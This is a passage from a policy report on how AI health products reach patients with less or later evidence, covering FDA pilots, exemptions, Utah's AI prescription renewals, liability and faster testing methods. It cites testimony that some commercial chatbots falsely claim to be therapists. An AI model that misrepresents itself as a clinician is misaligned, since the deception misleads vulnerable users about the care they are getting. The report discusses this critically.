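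To have an app listed permanently, the maker needs a study with a comparison group showing that the app improves patients' health or how they manage their care. If the maker has only preliminary data and a sound plan for such a study, BfArM can list the app provisionally for 12 months and extend the listing by up to 12 more. The maker sets its own price for the first year, within certain limits. After that, a price negotiated with the insurers applies.

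| | TEMPO | German fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Status at the start | No FDA authorisation for the intended use | Already on the market under European device law |
| What the maker can postpone | FDA review of safety and effectiveness | Proof that patients' care improves |
| Time limit | None in the founding notice | 12 months, or up to 24 with an extension |
| Comparison group | Not required by the notice | Required |
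| If the proof fails | Not specified | The app loses its place on the list |

The second row shows the most important difference. A German app must meet the legal requirements for selling a medical device before it can join the list, so the provisional period postpones proof that insurers are getting something for their money. TEMPO postpones the safety review as well. The German model would therefore be a useful guide to paying for unproven products, but a weaker guide to letting patients use unreviewed ones.

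The German example is also a limited guide to AI, because many of the apps contain little of it. They take patients with problems such as insomnia, depression or back pain through a fixed series of lessons and exercises, so they can't generate a harmful answer as a voice agent might.

Provisional listing can still waste money and patients' effort when an app turns out not to work. Suppose a maker charges €400 for a three-month course and doctors prescribe it 10,000 times before the study fails. The insurers have spent €4 million, and 10,000 patients have put effort into a useless course, some of them perhaps instead of seeing a therapist. The loss is limited because the provisional period ends, and BfArM has removed apps whose makers did not provide the proof. A removed app can stay on the market, but the insurers no longer have to pay for it.

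### What happens if a TEMPO product fails?

The FDA has not said how long a product can stay in the pilot. Hogan Lovells lists related open questions, including how a maker leaves or is removed, what happens if the data are negative or inconclusive, and whether a company could run one pilot after another.

The agency can start enforcing the rules again, and it expects participants to apply for authorisation on a timeline it discusses with them. Deciding when to resume enforcement is difficult. Suppose a maker aims to get blood pressure under control in half of its patients, but after six months has done so in only 38%. The maker may say an improved version is nearly ready and ask for another six months. By then several thousand patients may depend on the service, and ending it would disrupt their care. An official could find it easier to wait, and the maker could make the same argument again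 when the extension ends.

A fixed end date would change that, because the maker would need good results to continue and the FDA would not need to prove harm to stop it. Some people have proposed time-limited clearances for AI devices, which use the same principle. The agency could also publish each maker's performance goals at the start, so that nobody could quietly lower them later. Early release is worthwhile only if bad tools are withdrawn quickly, and without an end date the pilot provides little assurance of that.

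### Does payment by outcome help?

ACCESS provides some of the missing checks. An organisation that uses an ineffective product should miss its targets and earn less, whereas under ordinary fees it could keep billing for every session. Medicare will also publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and can expel organisations that fail to meet standards for quality, safety or outcomes. Abe Sutton, who runs Medicare's innovation centre, argues that ACCESS rewards measurable improvements in health while TEMPO helps produce the evidence to judge new technologies.

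However, paying for outcomes has the same problem as data without a control group. If Medicare pays when blood pressure falls, it will also pay for the 11-point drop that would have happened without the product. Companies would then have a reason to enroll patients who are likely to improve anyway, and adjusting for how sick patients are only partly corrects for this.

It also does little about rare harms. Imagine a product that raises the number of patients with controlled blood pressure from 500 to 600 in every 1,000, but causes ten serious falls. If the organisation gets $100 for each patient who reaches the target, it earns an extra $10,000, and the falls don't reduce that payment. Medicare could expel the organisation, but somebody would first have to connect the falls to the product.

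Harper told Fierce Healthcare that the ACCESS payment rates are fairly low, and that the idea of using new technology to get results at lower cost is almost built into them. Low rates make AI attractive, which may allow more people to get care. They also put pressure on clinicians' time, the main protection for patients while the product remains unproven.

### Who carries the risk in the meantime?

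When a product is used before it is proven, the risk falls first on patients and then on the clinicians who remain responsible for their care. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. The groups' members would benefit from this, but the argument is sound for faults that a clinician could not have seen. For example, a doctor who supervises an AI therapist has no practical way to test how it responds to thousands of different patients.

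Limbic set up its own medical group, which employs the supervising clinicians and takes on the financial risk if patients don't improve, so the company can't easily blame an outside doctor when something goes wrong. But the people who decide whether the AI is safe for a patient work for the company that sells it, and an outside clinician might be quicker to complain.

### The case for going ahead anyway

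Supporters compare TEMPO with what patients have now. A maker can already put a wellness app in an app store without FDA review if the app makes no medical claims. One supporter quoted in Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) calls the pilot a "middle ground" between that and full clearance, which she says is "just not built for software" and discourages companies from trying. Supporters can therefore argue that TEMPO adds oversight, because a company that might have sold a vague wellness product now reports its adverse events to the FDA. This argument is persuasive for makers that would otherwise have stayed in the app store, but less so for those that would have run a trial and applied for clearance.

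Their other main argument is that many patients would otherwise get no treatment. Limbic's product addresses a shortage of mental health professionals, works on a landline, and costs ACCESS patients nothing because the company waives their share of the fee. For a depressed 75-year-old who faces months on a waiting list, the right comparison is with no treatment, and an imperfect AI therapist might well be better. The same product would be a worse choice for someone who gives up a good human therapist to use it. Makers could show how common each case is by recording what care each patient was getting before and what they stopped.

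Morgan Lewis doubts that FDA authorisation was the main obstacle. Many digital health products don't need it, and others have struggled to get paid even with it. If the firm is right, most of the gain in access will come from ACCESS, which could have been limited to authorised products. TEMPO would mainly add newer kinds of product, such as AI therapy, where the evidence is thinnest and the FDA has the least experience.

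Harper answers that the existing rules predate generative AI and that somebody has to produce the first evidence under the regulator's supervision. The FDA is considering a broader version of this idea. In a discussion paper issued on 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate generative AI devices. Innolitics reports that one option is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, according to MedTech Dive. TEMPO's 40 places limit how many products can reach patients this way, but a general rule for generative AI might have no such limit.

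## Which AI health products skip review, and what makes developers test anyway?

Many AI health products reach patients without FDA review and without joining a pilot like TEMPO. Some fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, and for others the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The FDA doesn't check the evidence for these products before sale, so their makers largely decide how much testing to do.

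### What Congress took out of the definition

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. The two that matter most for AI are wellness software, which encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and some clinical decision support, which gives health professionals advice about patients. Decision support is excluded only if it meets all four conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

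| Condition | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns in signals | Software that reads CT scans, heart tracings or continuous glucose readings is still a device |
| It displays or analyses medical information | It can use patient records, published studies and treatment guidelines |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Software that advises patients doesn't qualify |
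| The professional can independently review the basis for the advice | The professional should not have to rely mainly on the software |

The first condition keeps image-reading AI, which makes up most of the FDA's list, under review. It covers more than hospital scans, because the FDA counts any photo that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if somebody took it for another reason.

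Congress also allowed the government to bring software back under review, after a public comment period, if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both kinds of software without first asking for public comment. It reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Guidance is not binding, but companies can use it to judge when the FDA is likely to act.

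Under the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had imposed conditions that were not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive for makers to add worse options to the list to avoid review. But the maker is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and a busy doctor may find a single answer easier to accept without checking.

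The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. It no longer requires review of a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test. The same program would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance leaves the cutoff between those two unclear. A sepsis warning concerns the next few hours, so it seems closer to the example that needs review, although Epic's first sepsis model had no FDA clearance.

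The change for wellness products reversed the FDA's earlier position. In mid-2025, the agency had warned the fitness wearable company WHOOP that a product estimating blood pressure was a medical device, whatever the company said it was for. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), such a product can now avoid review if it is non-invasive, is intended only for wellness and doesn't guide medical care. If its readings look like those doctors use, the company must have validated them, but the company's own testing can be enough, and no reviewer has to see it.

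A wellness product may suggest that a user see a health professional, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The American Hospital Association, a lobby group for hospitals, asks the FDA in *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) to clarify or drop this provision, because neither patients nor clinicians can do much with an unexplained suggestion. A falsely reassuring reading could be worse, because someone with high blood pressure whose wristband shows normal numbers every morning may see no reason to have it measured properly.

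Some of these exemptions are easier to withdraw than others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the law excludes wellness software that makes no reference to disease, while software that helps people live well with a disease depends on the FDA's enforcement discretion. The FDA could withdraw that discretion without Congress. It could also withdraw its policy on single recommendations, which the hospital association wants the agency to make permanent.

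For low-risk wellness products, the FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the rules that apply after sale, including quality standards and the duty to report injuries. The agency would therefore receive fewer injury reports, making a mistaken exemption harder to detect.

### One app, two wordings

Suppose a company builds an AI app that analyzes a person's sleep, work and exercise records and suggests changes to their routine. The company can describe the app in two ways.

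| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Tracks your routine, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety" | "Helps treat anxiety disorder" |
| Status | Wellness product, if it is low risk | Medical device |
| Evidence the FDA sees before sale | None | Probably a study showing that the app relieves anxiety |
| Duty to report serious injuries | Not enforced | Enforced |

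Both claims closely follow the FDA's examples of what does and doesn't count as wellness. The first requires some evidence, because doctors must generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps with the condition. But the company doesn't have to show that its app changes anyone's lifestyle, or that anyone feels less anxious.

If the company has money for 12 months and a study plus FDA review would take 18, it will probably choose the first wording even if the app would work as a treatment. People with an anxiety disorder may buy it anyway, and neither they nor their doctors will learn whether it helps.

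Careful wording may not be enough to avoid review, because the FDA also considers the product's advertising, screens and functions. If the app compared users' answers with a diagnostic threshold or advised them to change their medication, the first wording would not keep it out of review.

In 2024, for example, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users wellness recommendations, and said that this needed no FDA submission, according to MedTech Dive. Two years later it joined TEMPO with a product that gives AI advice and helps screen for diabetes, which is a medical claim.

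### Consumer chatbots

People ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about rashes, test results and drug doses. The decision support exclusion doesn't cover these conversations, because the chatbot is advising a patient rather than a clinician. The makers' better argument is that they intend the product for general use, since the legal definition of a medical device depends on intended use.

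Opinions differ on whether that argument should succeed. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) describes a viewpoint article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, according to which general-purpose language models probably meet the definition of a device yet remain largely unregulated. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview for now. A start-up that sells a chatbot for diagnosing skin conditions has to deal with the FDA, while a general chatbot can answer the same question about the same photo without review. The start-up may well have tested its product more thoroughly on skin photos.

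The gap is especially wide in mental health. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Under TEMPO, Limbic has to exclude people with suicidal thoughts and send the FDA data on its AI therapist. The maker of a general chatbot has neither obligation to the FDA, even when someone with suicidal thoughts turns to the chatbot for help.

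The FDA's August discussion paper proposes judging generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Patient-facing products might need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also accepts that an instruction still counts as one even if the product tells users to talk to their doctor.

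These ideas would apply to a general chatbot only if the FDA first decided that it was a device. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would cover general chatbots, but regulators would need a way to separate medical advice from everything else a chatbot does. They could test how chatbots respond to a fixed set of dangerous situations, such as a user describing stroke symptoms, without reviewing every possible use.

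### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some hospitals write their own AI, for example to predict which patients are likely to get worse overnight. The four conditions for decision support are the same no matter who built the software. A hospital's model could be excluded from review if it uses ordinary records and doctors can check its reasoning, but a model that reads scans could not.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

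Cost is a good reason to have separate rules for hospitals that build their own models. Innolitics estimates that an ordinary 510(k) costs $1.65 million. For a company that sells its product to 700 hospitals, that comes to about $2,400 per hospital, but a hospital that builds a model for itself would have to pay the whole amount. Unlike an outside company, the hospital also has access to the records of the patients on whom it will use the model. It can run the model for a few months without using the predictions in care, then compare them with what happened.

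When a hospital builds its own model, the people who built it may also decide whether it works. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that centres like hers scrutinise AI tools, but that it is often unclear who must make sure performance doesn't decline later. A lighter framework could address both problems by requiring someone outside the development team to approve the test results and repeat the test every year. It would also need a rule for sharing models between hospitals, because a second hospital's patients may differ from those the model was tested on.

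### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

States can also open a route to market. On 6 January 2026, the day the FDA issued its new guidance, Utah announced that the company Doctronic would use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's AI office can relax state rules for a company for one to three years while monitoring the results.

To get a renewal, a patient confirms that they are in Utah, names the drug, chooses a pharmacy, uploads identification and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The AI can renew about 190 drugs, including blood pressure drugs, antidepressants and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances.

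A second company, Nolla Health, launched a pilot in September in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Both companies plan to reduce doctors' involvement in stages.

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clinician authorises every request | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| 2 | Doctors check 10% of cases | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a doctor reviews the cases daily afterwards |
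| 3 | Doctors check a random sample | Doctors review a sample every week |

Doctronic's pre-launch evidence was only loosely related to the task. In its own 2025 study, the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent-care video or phone cases and agreed with their treatment plan in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Deciding whether someone with a sore throat needs antibiotics is different from noticing that a patient's long-standing blood pressure drug has become unsafe because their kidneys are failing.

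The first results from the pilot itself cover five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and a second doctor reviewed the rest. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720, the first doctor would disagree with about 65 of those, and both doctors would disagree with about 22. The AI would refer the other 280 requests to a clinician, and doctors thought 31% of such referrals were overly cautious.

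These numbers are encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The 97% is also biased upward, because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests. That would reduce unnecessary referrals, but it could also let through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped.

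After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefits yet, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

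Early safety results can't rule out rare harms. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a plan for doctors to review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients. Even if none of them were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as one in 84. Later stages would cover more patients with less checking. If 10 of 2,000 renewals were dangerous and doctors checked 10% of cases, they would probably see only one of the ten, and that patient might already have the drug.

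In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the pilot only after it was live. The state refused to stop the pilot but set up a joint working group with the board. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the records of a patient's usual provider, which could reveal a new diagnosis or test result the patient forgot to mention. In August the pilot was still in its first stage, and the state had begun an independent review of the results.

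Utah has since expanded the experiment. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has brought in evaluators from outside the companies. That should make later results more credible than the first ones.

### Does Utah's permission count under federal law?

In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's product is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA authorised it before the pilot began.

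Under the FDA's reading of the law, neither product seems to qualify for the decision support exclusion once the AI prescribes without a doctor's approval, because it no longer advises a professional. Nolla's app also chooses treatments partly from pictures of the patient's face, which the FDA would count as medical images. Treating acne or high blood pressure doesn't sound like general wellness either. The FDA has nevertheless signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene over the renewals, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The companies therefore depend on the agency's restraint, and a later commissioner could decide to intervene.

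The limits Nolla sets on its product may matter more to patients than the product's legal status. The AI can choose only from treatments the company has approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Choosing the wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than wrongly renewing a heart drug, so the acne pilot is the safer place to learn whether AI can prescribe alone.

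### Why a developer might test less

When no regulator asks for evidence, companies make a business decision about whether to test. Much of the evidence on how they decide comes from lawyers, executives and lobby groups. These sources see the decisions firsthand, but many have a stake in how regulators respond, and their accounts don't measure how much companies test.

Avoiding FDA review saves companies time and money. Going straight to market can have "a significant impact on market strategy, costs and timing", according to *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Loeb & Loeb. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". For instance, companies build administrative tools while they wait for the FDA to explain what it wants for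 riskier ones. This does not always hurt patients, because a tool that drafts appointment letters needs less testing than one that chooses drugs, but harm comes when a company keeps the risky function and changes only what it claims the product is for.

Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for industry, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that sharp category lines could lead makers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk instead.

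Competition adds to the pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger say that when small, cautious companies used to ask the FDA about features similar to those large technology companies already sold, the FDA told them their products were devices. The small companies then faced review while the large ones kept selling. The new wellness guidance removes some of that unfairness by letting small companies skip review too.

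A company that must show investors paying customers before its money runs out also has a reason to put off a long study. Erez Kaminski, whose company Ketryx sells compliance software to device makers, says that whether developers go ahead with generative AI or wait for guidance depends on their size and how much risk they will accept. Studies that compare recalls at listed and private companies are one way to examine whether investors' expectations affect safety.

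### Why a developer might test more

Customers can demand evidence that the law does not require. Suppose a company charges hospitals $50,000 a year for a tool, and a good study would cost $500,000. If 40 hospitals refuse to buy the tool without the study, the company loses $2 million a year in sales by skipping it. If only five refuse, it loses $250,000 a year and may decide to skip the study.

Hospital purchasing is a real but uneven check on these products. Large teaching hospitals are more likely than small practices to refuse a product, because they have staff who can judge a study. Owens thinks it is the vendor's job to supply products that keep working well, but says from experience that "that's not always happening".

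Insurers could push developers to test more uniformly, as in Germany's app scheme, where lasting payment depends on a controlled study. This pressure is weaker in US radiology, where practices get no dedicated payment for checking AI. When someone downloads a wellness app, there may be no insurer or hospital involved.

Reputation best motivates developers to test a product when outsiders can test it too and publish what they find. Epic released a better sepsis model the year after the Michigan team published its finding that the first one performed poorly, though the timing doesn't prove the bad publicity caused the improvement. Outsiders need access to the software and to patient outcomes, which they rarely have for a consumer app.

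A company may even want regulation to protect its reputation. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies face a patchwork of rules or "bad actors and reactionary responses". UpDoc already has a cleared product, so stricter rules would also hold back its competitors. But his worry is reasonable, since one scandal could make hospitals distrust careful companies as well as careless ones.

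### Who should answer for errors?

The threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to test, but only if they expect to pay for the harm their products cause. Who should be responsible became a public dispute in October 2026, when provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, as Vaidya reported.

Doctors have worried for some time about being held liable for AI errors. In 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, said of a new federal rule on discriminatory algorithms that "you, solely the clinician, are liable now", according to Law360. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" position in which doctors answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand.

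Developers put more weight on the clinician's role. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, AI companies and health systems, wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. This is fair when the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. For example, a doctor can easily correct a drug recommendation if she can see that the program missed an allergy in the notes.

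The Cures Act relies on the same safeguard, exempting decision support from review because a professional can check the basis for its advice. But in the mammogram experiment, radiologists often followed wrong suggestions they were free to reject. If doctors do the same with exempt software, the maker has skipped review because of a check that isn't working, and the doctor may get the blame. The FDA considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, but its new guidance also lets makers give doctors a more general explanation of how the software works.

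The two sides also disagree about monitoring. Hospitals and medical groups told the FDA that manufacturers should do it, according to MedTech Dive. MDMA, a manufacturers' lobby group, replied that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale. But alerts from Epic's first sepsis model surged when COVID-19 arrived, even though nobody had changed its code, which suggests that locked models can need monitoring too.

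The FDA can require makers to test and monitor their devices, but courts and state law largely decide who pays an injured patient. That can determine whether a maker runs a test. Suppose a $1 million test would prevent 20 injuries, and each successful claim would lead to $100,000 in damages. The table shows what a maker would save in damages by running the test.

| Who pays the damages | All 20 patients claim | One in five claims |
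|---|---|---|
| The maker pays everything | $2 million, so it tests | $400,000, so it doesn't |
| The maker pays 60% | $1.2 million, so it tests | $240,000, so it doesn't |
| Hospitals and doctors pay everything | Nothing, so it doesn't | Nothing, so it doesn't |

If hospitals and doctors pay, they have a reason to demand the test, but they would find it hard to organise. The $2 million split among 500 hospitals is $4,000 each, so no single hospital would spend $1 million to avoid its share. The maker can run one test for all of them, which is the best argument for the providers' position.

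The second column shows why liability alone is not enough. Patients can't sue over an error that nobody traces to the software. A start-up with little money also has less to fear from a large claim, because it can't pay more than it has. Liability therefore works better alongside monitoring that detects errors and insurance that pays the resulting claims. Studies of other medical devices that moved to lighter review also examine whether the threat of lawsuits kept manufacturers careful.

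Holding the maker liable for every error would create different problems. A hospital that never pays for errors has less reason to train its staff or test the software on its own patients. The maker might also withdraw a useful product, or make a vaguer claim about it and say that the doctor was supposed to decide. The hospitals' own requests are in tension, because their association wants makers held to standards for measuring performance after sale but also wants the exemption for single recommendations made permanent.

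A sensible division of responsibility would hold each party accountable for the errors it can most easily prevent. The maker would answer for faults a proper test would have found, the hospital for installing the software badly or ignoring an update, and the doctor for overlooking a mistake that was obvious from the patient's notes. Large hospitals can already ask for something like this in purchase contracts, along with the test results. A small practice has less bargaining power, and someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no contract to negotiate.

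## Can testing be made faster without being made weaker?

Most of the routes described so far save time by requiring less evidence from makers or letting them supply it later. Other methods are meant to save time without reducing the evidence, by changing how makers collect it or how regulators review it. Each involves a trade-off, and several work only for certain kinds of product.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

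With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a maker does not have to file a new 510(k) for each significant change the plan covers, because the FDA reviews those changes once, together with the product. Under the agency's guidance, the plan describes each change, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The changes have to stay within the product's intended use.

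For the fictional bleeding detector, a plan might let the company retrain the software every six months on scans from more types of scanner. Each version would have to catch at least 90% of bleeds in a set of test scans, and at least 85% on older scanners. If a version caught 93% overall but only 81% on older scanners, the company could not release it under the plan. Four successful updates would avoid about 19 months of review, at the 2025 median of 142 days each, but the company would still have to do all the testing.

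Patients lose a reviewer who sees the results before release. That matters most if the company keeps using the same small test. A version that really catches 88% of bleeds has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 90% on a set of 100, so a company that tries several slightly different versions may well have one pass by luck. A good plan would require fresh scans for each test and a record of failed attempts.

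The FDA accepted the first plans in 2020, years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One early plan covered Caption Guidance, software that guides staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. Most AI devices still have no plan. Makers can already release minor updates without a new submission, and they often can't predict the major ones. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to start on the plan while designing the product, because it must be part of the product's first application.

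### Why the FDA gave up on certifying companies

From 2017 to 2022 the FDA ran a more ambitious pilot, Software Precertification (Pre-Cert), which would have judged the company before the product. A company that showed a culture of quality could have had a shorter review for its software, or none for lower-risk products, and would then have reported how the software performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. The FDA planned to assess them on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and how actively they looked for problems.

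The programme's legal basis was weak from the start. US law requires the FDA to judge devices, and in 2018 three Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, asked what authority the agency had to run it. The FDA tried to work within existing law by using the De Novo route, but this left few products to test the idea on. It ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation.

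The pilot was also too small to show whether a company's rating predicted the safety of its products. To find out, the FDA could have rated 50 companies, reviewed their next products in the usual way, and checked whether the highly rated companies had fewer serious problems. Without such evidence, Pre-Cert relied on the same assumption as Harrison.ai's petition, that a good record carries over to the next product.

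### Accuracy tests in place of reader studies

Replacing most reader studies with standalone accuracy tests, as Harrison.ai wants, would save radiologists a lot of time. But the same accuracy can lead to quite different results for patients.

In a hypothetical set of 100 scans with a tumour, a radiologist alone finds 85, and the software finds 92, including 10 of the 15 that the radiologist misses. If the radiologist acts on all ten of those marks, the two together find 95. If the radiologist dismisses nine of the ten as false alarms, they find 86. They could even find fewer than 85 if the radiologist relaxes and overlooks some tumours that the software leaves unmarked. An accuracy test of the software alone would give 92% in all three cases.

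Replacing reader studies with standalone tests is safest where a clinician's reaction matters little, as with software that only measures the size of a heart chamber. The FDA already accepts standalone tests for triage tools, although staff can still put too much trust in a scan the software hasn't flagged. For software that detects many findings, a maker could run a reader study on a few common and a few rare ones, and standalone tests on the rest. That would save much of the cost, but someone would first have to check past reader studies to see whether radiologists respond similarly to different findings.

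### Running a tool silently

A hospital can also run the software on real patients' cases as they arrive but hide its output from staff. Nobody acts on the output, so a wrong answer harms no one. The FDA calls this "shadow deployment", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Such a test can be quick. A hospital that does 2,000 head scans a month, and finds bleeding in 2% of them, would see 100 bleeds in about 11 weeks. Ten such hospitals together would see that many in about a week. The test would include the hospital's own scanners and the usual small share of ill patients, so it would give a realistic count of false alerts.

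Somebody still has to establish the right answers. Experts could reread only the scans on which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, about 500 of the 5,000 at the accuracy assumed earlier. They would also need to reread a sample of the scans that both had called clear, because otherwise nobody would find the bleeds that both missed.

Silent testing can't show how clinicians react to the software's output, so it complements a reader study more than it replaces one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the FDA for examples of when silent results would be reliable enough to support a review. Image triage seems a good candidate, but conversational AI is a poor one because it can't exchange questions and answers with patients while hidden.

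### A randomised trial inside a screening programme

MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, shows that even a large randomised trial can be fairly easy to recruit for when it is part of a service people already use. The women came for their usual screening, and a computer assigned each to one of two ways of reading the images. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored up to 9, and two read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read everything. The trial enrolled 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, more than 5,000 a month.

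The earlier results showed more cancers found and hardly more false alarms, but some of the extra cancers might have been slow-growing ones that would never have hurt anyone. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore included a count of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and tend to be more dangerous.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
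| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI as no worse than usual reading if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore gives good evidence that Swedish radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without missing more interval cancers, but it doesn't prove that AI prevents these cancers.

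The method saved time on recruitment and follow-up, but the trial still had to wait for interval cancers, which can take up to two years to appear. The final results came almost five years after the first woman joined. The trial tested one company's software, which the company may have changed since. A trial of this kind could finish within months for conditions whose outcomes appear sooner, such as bleeding in the brain or sepsis.

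### Would Swedish results count in America?

Foreign studies can spare a maker from repeating work. The FDA accepts them if researchers followed good clinical practice and the results apply to US patients. The second condition is harder to meet for AI, because the software's effect depends on local care as well as on the patients.

The results of MASAI, a Swedish trial, may not carry over to the United States. Much of the benefit came from replacing the second radiologist, but usually only one American radiologist reads a screening mammogram. American radiologists also call back far more women without cancer, more than 8% in the US study by Lehman and colleagues compared with about 1.5% in Sweden. Software that adds few false alarms when Swedish radiologists use it might add more, or fewer, when American radiologists do.

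A maker could close much of this gap without a second trial of 106,000 women by running the software silently at several US hospitals to check its accuracy and doing a reader study with American radiologists. Foreign data are even more useful for rare conditions, where a US study might take years to find enough cases. They save the least time for tools that depend on how clinicians work, since that differs most between countries.

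### Clearances that lapse

MASAI produced its results in stages, so a regulator could in principle have allowed the software on the basis of the detection results and made continued sale depend on the interval cancer results. Supporters of time-limited clearance want to apply this idea to AI devices generally. Clearance would end after, say, two years unless a good study confirmed the benefit.

In the earlier worked example, a two-year limit keeps a bad tool in use for two years at most. If a tool has a 90% chance of being good, releasing it with this limit prevents an expected 90 − 12, or 78, harms, compared with 72 if it is tested for a year first. At a 70% chance, releasing it prevents only 70 − 36, or 34, compared with 56. A time limit therefore suits products that already have fairly good evidence and works poorly for products about which little is known.

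An ordinary 510(k) clearance has no expiry date, so the FDA would probably need new powers to do this widely. Officials may also be tempted to extend a deadline once hospitals depend on a product. A study becomes harder to run after release, because a hospital that has paid for a tool may not agree to withhold it from half its patients. Regulators could reduce that risk by requiring the maker to enrol the study's first patients before the sale.

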